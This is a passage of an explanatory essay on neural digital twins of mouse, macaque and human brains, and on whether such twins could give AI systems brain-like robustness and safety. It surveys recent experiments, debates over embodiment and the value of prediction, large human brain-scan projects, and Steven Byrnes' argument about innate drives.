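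The dispute affects how researchers should build twins. If robustness arises when the brain combines many neurons, a twin of a few hundred cells may miss it even if it predicts each cell perfectly. Lonnqvist and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and call for larger recordings. Guo and colleagues' procedure provides recordings of how neurons respond to adversarial images, which Mineault and colleagues say the field lacks, but so far it covers very few neurons.

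Robust networks and brains may also work differently. When Guo and colleagues compared candidate models of IT, a network with adversarial training scored best on all three of their measures. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports no such advantage on a measure based on the information that bears on a decision. Adversarial training made nine networks less like ordinary networks, but no closer to macaque V4 and IT. If that result holds, brains may have a different form of robustness for twins to capture, and making a network more brain-like is a separate goal from making it more robust.

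### Experiments since the roadmap

The most direct test would be to train a network only to imitate neurons, on a large scale, and then test it with adversarial attacks. In 2024 Mineault and colleagues knew of nobody who had tried this. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues did something close to the first step in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026). They trained eight designs of twin on V1 recordings from three freely moving mice, then froze the twins and added simple classifiers to see what visual information they contained. The best design identified the angle of a striped pattern, out of eight possible angles, 78% of the time. Most designs did little better than chance at judging the direction of moving dots. The study did not test adversarial attacks, so it doesn't show whether training on neurons alone produces robustness.

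The *Mouse vs. AI* competition (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025) tested the reverse, whether AI systems that learn to see robustly also become more like a brain. Mice and AI agents had five seconds to reach a grey object among trees and shrubs in the same virtual landscape. The agents trained in normal conditions and in fog, and the organisers then tested them in three conditions that the entrants had not seen. The robustness score gave equal weight to an agent's average success rate and its success rate in its worst condition.

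A separate contest scored how well an agent's internal activity predicted the activity of neurons in the mouse visual cortex. The organisers fitted a linear readout after training to make these predictions. Entrants could not train their agents on neural data, so the contest did not test whether robustness carries over from neurons to AI.

The same team won both contests with very different networks. In *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) report scoring 95.4% for robustness with a network that had only two convolutional layers, while their 24-layer network scored 66%. Their winning network for predicting the activity of mouse neurons had 16 convolutional layers and about twelve times as many parameters. Expert mice routinely succeeded in more than 70% of trials, but comparing this with the agents' scores reveals little about robustness, since a mouse can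 also fail because it is tired or distracted.

Pham and colleagues conclude that simple networks tend to be more robust, while deeper ones tend to be more similar to the brain. The evidence for a general rule is thin, because they tuned each network for a separate contest and the task was narrow. Fog and changes in lighting are also much milder than adversarial attacks. Still, their agent was robust without neural data or the network design that best predicted the mouse's neurons.

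## From predicting neurons to a human-like system

Neural data augmentation copies some of the brain's responses into an AI model without explaining them. A less direct route is to study how a sensory twin computes robust features, then build AI systems on the same principle. That principle could be useful in many AI systems without requiring new recordings for each one. But this route works only if the twin computes as the brain does, which training does not guarantee.

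### Inside the mouse model

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, in *Manifolds and Modules* (2025; longer version published January 2026), studied the units inside the digital twin of the mouse visual cortex that Wang and colleagues had built. They tested these units as a physiologist would test neurons, by showing the model simple moving patterns and recording each unit's response over time.

The core of this twin has two stages. An encoder with ten convolutional layers extracts features from short stretches of film, and a recurrent stage then carries information forward from one moment to the next. The readout follows. The researchers used 88 sequences of drifting stripes, lines and dots, and compared the units' responses with published recordings from the retina and V1 of real mice. They asked three questions:

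- Can one tell from the activity which pattern the model is seeing?
- Do the units fall into the same kinds of groups as real neurons?
- Does the activity of the whole population change over time as it does in the mouse?

On the first question, the recurrent stage was most similar to the mouse visual system. In the mouse retina and V1, responses to the same kind of pattern clustered together. Responses to different kinds of pattern were mixed together in the encoder's first layer and separated most clearly at the recurrent stage. Bertram and colleagues also averaged four standard measures of similarity to V1. The recurrent stage scored 0.53, compared with 0.21 to 0.32 for the encoder layers.

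The groups of units looked less like biology. Neurons in the mouse retina fall into distinct types, while those in V1 vary continuously. The encoder had a group of units, not found in the retina, that responded strongly to everything. In the 2025 paper, the researchers traced these units to padding, the filler values that convolutional networks add around the edges of an image. At the readout stage, the units split into sharply separate groups whose members responded almost identically. Adding up these features gave a smooth range of predicted responses, as in V1, but too many of the responses were brief bursts.

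The model only partly matched how the mouse's neural activity changed over time. In the mouse, the activity evoked by each kind of pattern followed its own bundle of paths. In the model, such bundles were absent from the encoder and appeared from the recurrent stage onwards, but they crossed less often than in the mouse. Noise in the recordings could explain some of the mouse's extra crossings, though the researchers doubt it explains all of them. They call the model only a "partial digital twin" in its dynamics.

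The study covers only one model and a narrow set of artificial patterns, and it measures the bundles in a new way. Comparing the encoder with the retina is also a demanding test, since Wang and colleagues trained the network on responses from the cortex and nothing pushed its early layers to behave like a retina. Even so, the padding units show how the indirect route could go wrong, because someone studying the encoder to learn what makes vision robust might mistake a side effect of the software for a principle of biology.

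Bertram and colleagues suggest two changes to the design but did not build either. The first is to add recurrence to the early layers, because the retina extracts features and shapes their timing together. The second is to give the readout fewer, more mixed features, to reflect the variety of real cell types.

### Equal accuracy, different representations

The eight mouse V1 twins that Lima and colleagues trained show the same problem in another way. They learned from the same recordings with the same objective and differed only in encoder design. Two of them predicted the neurons about equally well by the usual score, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533, but they didn't make the same information available. The first identified stripe angles 78% of the time, and the second only 61%.

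Accuracy is still informative, because across the eight designs, better predictions went with better detection of faint targets (correlation 0.88) and better recognition of angles (0.79). The more accurate twins also spread their activity over more independent patterns, which brought them closer to the roughly 1/n decline found in mouse V1. These are only trends, since there were just eight designs and they were related. Lima and colleagues also cite a study by Dario Liscai and colleagues, who found that pushing a twin's output towards V1's pattern of activity made its predictions less accurate. Pursuing accuracy alone may therefore produce a less brain-like model.

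Experiments on animals can expose differences between models that prediction scores don't show. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* tested leading models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Researchers used the models to design images that should drive neurons to precise levels of firing, then showed the images to monkeys. This test revealed differences between the models. It is harder than ordinary prediction because each model must generate an image that produces the intended firing, and its errors about a neuron show up in the monkey's response. For the indirect route, it makes sense to treat anything found inside a twin as a hypothesis and test it in the animal before building AI on it.

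### Whether prediction can explain

Neuroscientists disagree about how much such models can teach them. Serre and Pavlick expect self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from raw data without human labels, to transform neuroscience, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026). But in *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), they argue that accurate prediction is not yet understanding, and that researchers still have to link a model's computations to the brain's mechanisms.

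In his Transmitter essay *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, Zador (2026) is more worried. He compares the new models to the epicycles of ancient astronomy, circles moving on circles that predicted the planets' positions for a thousand years without explaining them. He also cites a neural network trained on simulated orbits, which predicted the planets' movements but did not discover the laws behind them. There may be no short explanation to find. *Why neural foundation models work*, also in The Transmitter, raises the possibility that models with so many parameters will never yield anything as compact as Newton's laws.

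How much this matters for AI safety depends on the route. A developer who copies brain responses into a classifier doesn't need an explanation if the classifier passes robustness tests, but the indirect route requires one. The orbit example also suggests that a model that hasn't learned the underlying laws is likely to fail on cases unlike its training data, where robust perception is most needed.

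The dispute reached *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026, in an exchange between Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington. They debate whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether explaining it requires modelling the body (The Transmitter, *Future of AI brain models sparks debate*, 2026). The timing reflects the tens of millions of dollars that several teams are spending on the bet that brain models will keep improving with more data, as language models did.

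Brunton had already argued for modelling the body in *Breaking the jar*, an essay in The Transmitter that she wrote with the neuroscientist John Tuthill. They give the example of a dead trout, whose limp body undulates and surges upstream in a suitable current because the water and the body's mechanics are enough to produce the motion. A network could therefore learn to reproduce a fish's swimming while controlling it quite differently from the fish's brain. Brunton and Tuthill argue that a foundation model of an animal needs more than the tracked positions of its joints, because the brain controls muscles, and the muscles produce the forces that move the joints.

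They also object to one-way models of vision. Most inputs to the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the retina and the cortex, come from outside the retina, and many of them are feedback from V1. This criticism also applies to sensory twins. The body seems to matter less for prediction alone, since removing information about running speed and pupil size hardly reduced the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' twin. But those mice had their heads held still, so the experiment left out much of what a body does for vision.

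In the roadmap, Mineault and colleagues are more pragmatic on both questions. They would accept copying robustness without fully explaining it, and they include a body only in embodied twins.

### Building an embodied twin

The plan for an embodied twin has four steps:

1. Researchers record an animal's brain activity and behaviour, then train a model to predict the next brain state from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. If s(t) is the state of the brain and i(t) the stimulus, the model learns a function f such that s(t+1) ≈ f(s(t), s(t−1), …, i(t)).
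2. They connect the model to a virtual body in a physics simulator and place it in a virtual world, which closes the loop between movement and sensation.
3. They fine-tune the model in this world. During the first step it always received the animal's true past, but now it has to live with its own mistakes. Small errors can add up until the virtual animal is in a situation that the recordings never covered.
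4. They compare it with the real animal. In the embodied Turing test, which Zador and his collaborators proposed in 2023, a simulated animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a living one.

The best-known step in this direction is a virtual rat that Diego Aldarondo, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. They recorded the movements of real rats and built a realistic rat body in a simulator. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a system is rewarded for good results, to train a neural network to make the virtual body imitate the recorded movements. They compared the network's activity with recordings from the rats' motor cortex and sensorimotor striatum, two brain areas involved in movement. The network's activity predicted the recorded neural activity better than any feature of the rats' movements did.

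This result supports Brunton and Tuthill's argument. The researchers had not trained the network on neural activity, so the resemblance came from solving the same control problem with a similar body. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks* also supports the argument, reporting that networks that first learned basic reaching movements with a simulated body developed activity closer to that of the cortex.

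But the virtual rat is a long way from an embodied twin of a whole animal. It computes how to carry out movements taken from recordings. It doesn't model how a rat decides where to go, what to fear or whether to approach another rat, which are the decisions a safety researcher would most want to copy. Most published virtual bodies are also little more than skeletons, according to Brunton and Tuthill. They think the adult fruit fly is the animal closest to having a fully integrated model, because researchers have mapped its wiring.

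The more immediate benefit is to neuroscience. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of this kind of model, describes how researchers can replay recorded movements in a simulated body to work out quantities they could not measure in the animal. They can also disturb any part of the simulation to test a hypothesis.

### The assumption behind embodied twins

Very many systems could reproduce a person's recorded behaviour, including some that would act dangerously in new situations. The case for safety depends on most of the dangerous ones being ruled out when a system must also match brain activity and work through a human-like body, but nobody has tested this.

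Extra constraints should rule out some systems, but the evidence from sensory twins gives little reason to think the remaining ones would be alike. Lima and colleagues' twins of V1, one of the best-understood parts of the cortex, used the same neural data and still represented simple patterns differently. Models of a whole person would have far less data per neuron and could differ far more. Adding a body would also do little to restrict the system's goals, because a virtual person could pursue almost any goal that human limbs allow.

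The embodied Turing test would not be conclusive, because it judges behaviour in situations that the testers choose. Aran Nayebi's slides for Stanford CS375 (2026) describe a stricter standard, the NeuroAI Turing test, which compares internal activity as well as behaviour. A model passes if it is as similar to a brain as one brain is to another. This would catch a system that behaves correctly but works differently from a brain, at least in the conditions tested. The CATNIP Lab's *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* proposes designing the model from the start so that its internal parts correspond to identifiable parts of the brain, arranged around a controller that pursues hidden objectives. Researchers could then look for those objectives directly, which would be more useful for safety than a close match in behaviour.

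### Human data

Mineault and colleagues doubt that the brain scans behind most human twins are detailed enough. Functional MRI measures blood oxygen, which follows neural activity with a delay of seconds, and each voxel (the smallest unit of a scan) averages over tens of thousands of neurons. As a result, many different models fit the scans equally well. In 2024, Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 vision models with scans of people looking at photographs and found that models with quite different designs and training goals predicted the scans almost equally well.

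The roadmap therefore favors building a twin from recordings of single neurons in macaques and then adapting it to people. This approach makes sense for vision, since macaque and human visual systems are similar. It offers much less for language or social norms, which a simulated person would also need.

Two large projects have nevertheless chosen human scans. In March 2026 Meta released TRIBE v2, which Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2* describes as a foundation model that predicts how the human brain processes complex stimuli. The first version, from 2025, took features from existing AI models for text, sound and video, and learned to map them to scans of people watching films. This approach is efficient for neuroscience but a poor source of robustness for AI, because a brain model that uses features from AI models is likely to have their weaknesses too.

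The other is the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced in November 2026. Its team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of data from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is about 140 hours per person. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife, Mary, and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding the project. Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

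The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten rounds of experiments, each adding a new area of mental function. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The project combines MRI using a very strong 7-tesla magnet, which shows in fine detail where brain activity occurs, with magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields and shows when it occurs.

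This would partly address the shortage of data. Many hours from each person help average out noise, and the second kind of scan supplies the timing that MRI lacks. But the team records the two kinds of scan in separate sessions and has to match them up, and neither can pick out single neurons. The Transmitter reports continuing questions about whether the project is feasible and how useful it would be to science. The institute's stated goals are better neuroscience and better treatment of brain disorders, and it could achieve both without producing anything useful for AI safety.

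### Innate drives

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has a more basic objection that better recordings of the cortex would not answer. His 2022 essay series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex, starts with little knowledge and learns throughout life. The other consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits are largely innate. It produces drives such as hunger, fear and the social instincts, and supplies the rewards that the first system learns from.

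On this view, the adult cortex is the wrong thing to study for safety because it resembles a trained AI model, whose contents depend on what its training rewarded. Researchers who want an AI system to care about people would learn more from the innate circuits that make humans care about one another. Byrnes also warns that discovering how the cortex learns could help developers build more capable AI without making its goals safer.

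The objection matters little for sensory twins, which have no goals. It is more serious for embodied twins, because their promise depends on copying human caution and cooperation. Recordings of an adult would capture how that person's drives had shaped their behaviour so far. But if the twin then kept learning without the same drives, it could gradually lose that caution and cooperation.

Mineault and colleagues deal with motivation mainly in another of their seven proposals, to infer the brain's "loss functions", the objectives that guide its learning. If Byrnes is right, an embodied twin would also depend on progress in inferring these objectives. The hypothalamus and brainstem lie deep in the brain, where recording is harder, and the mouse and macaque vision twins include neither.
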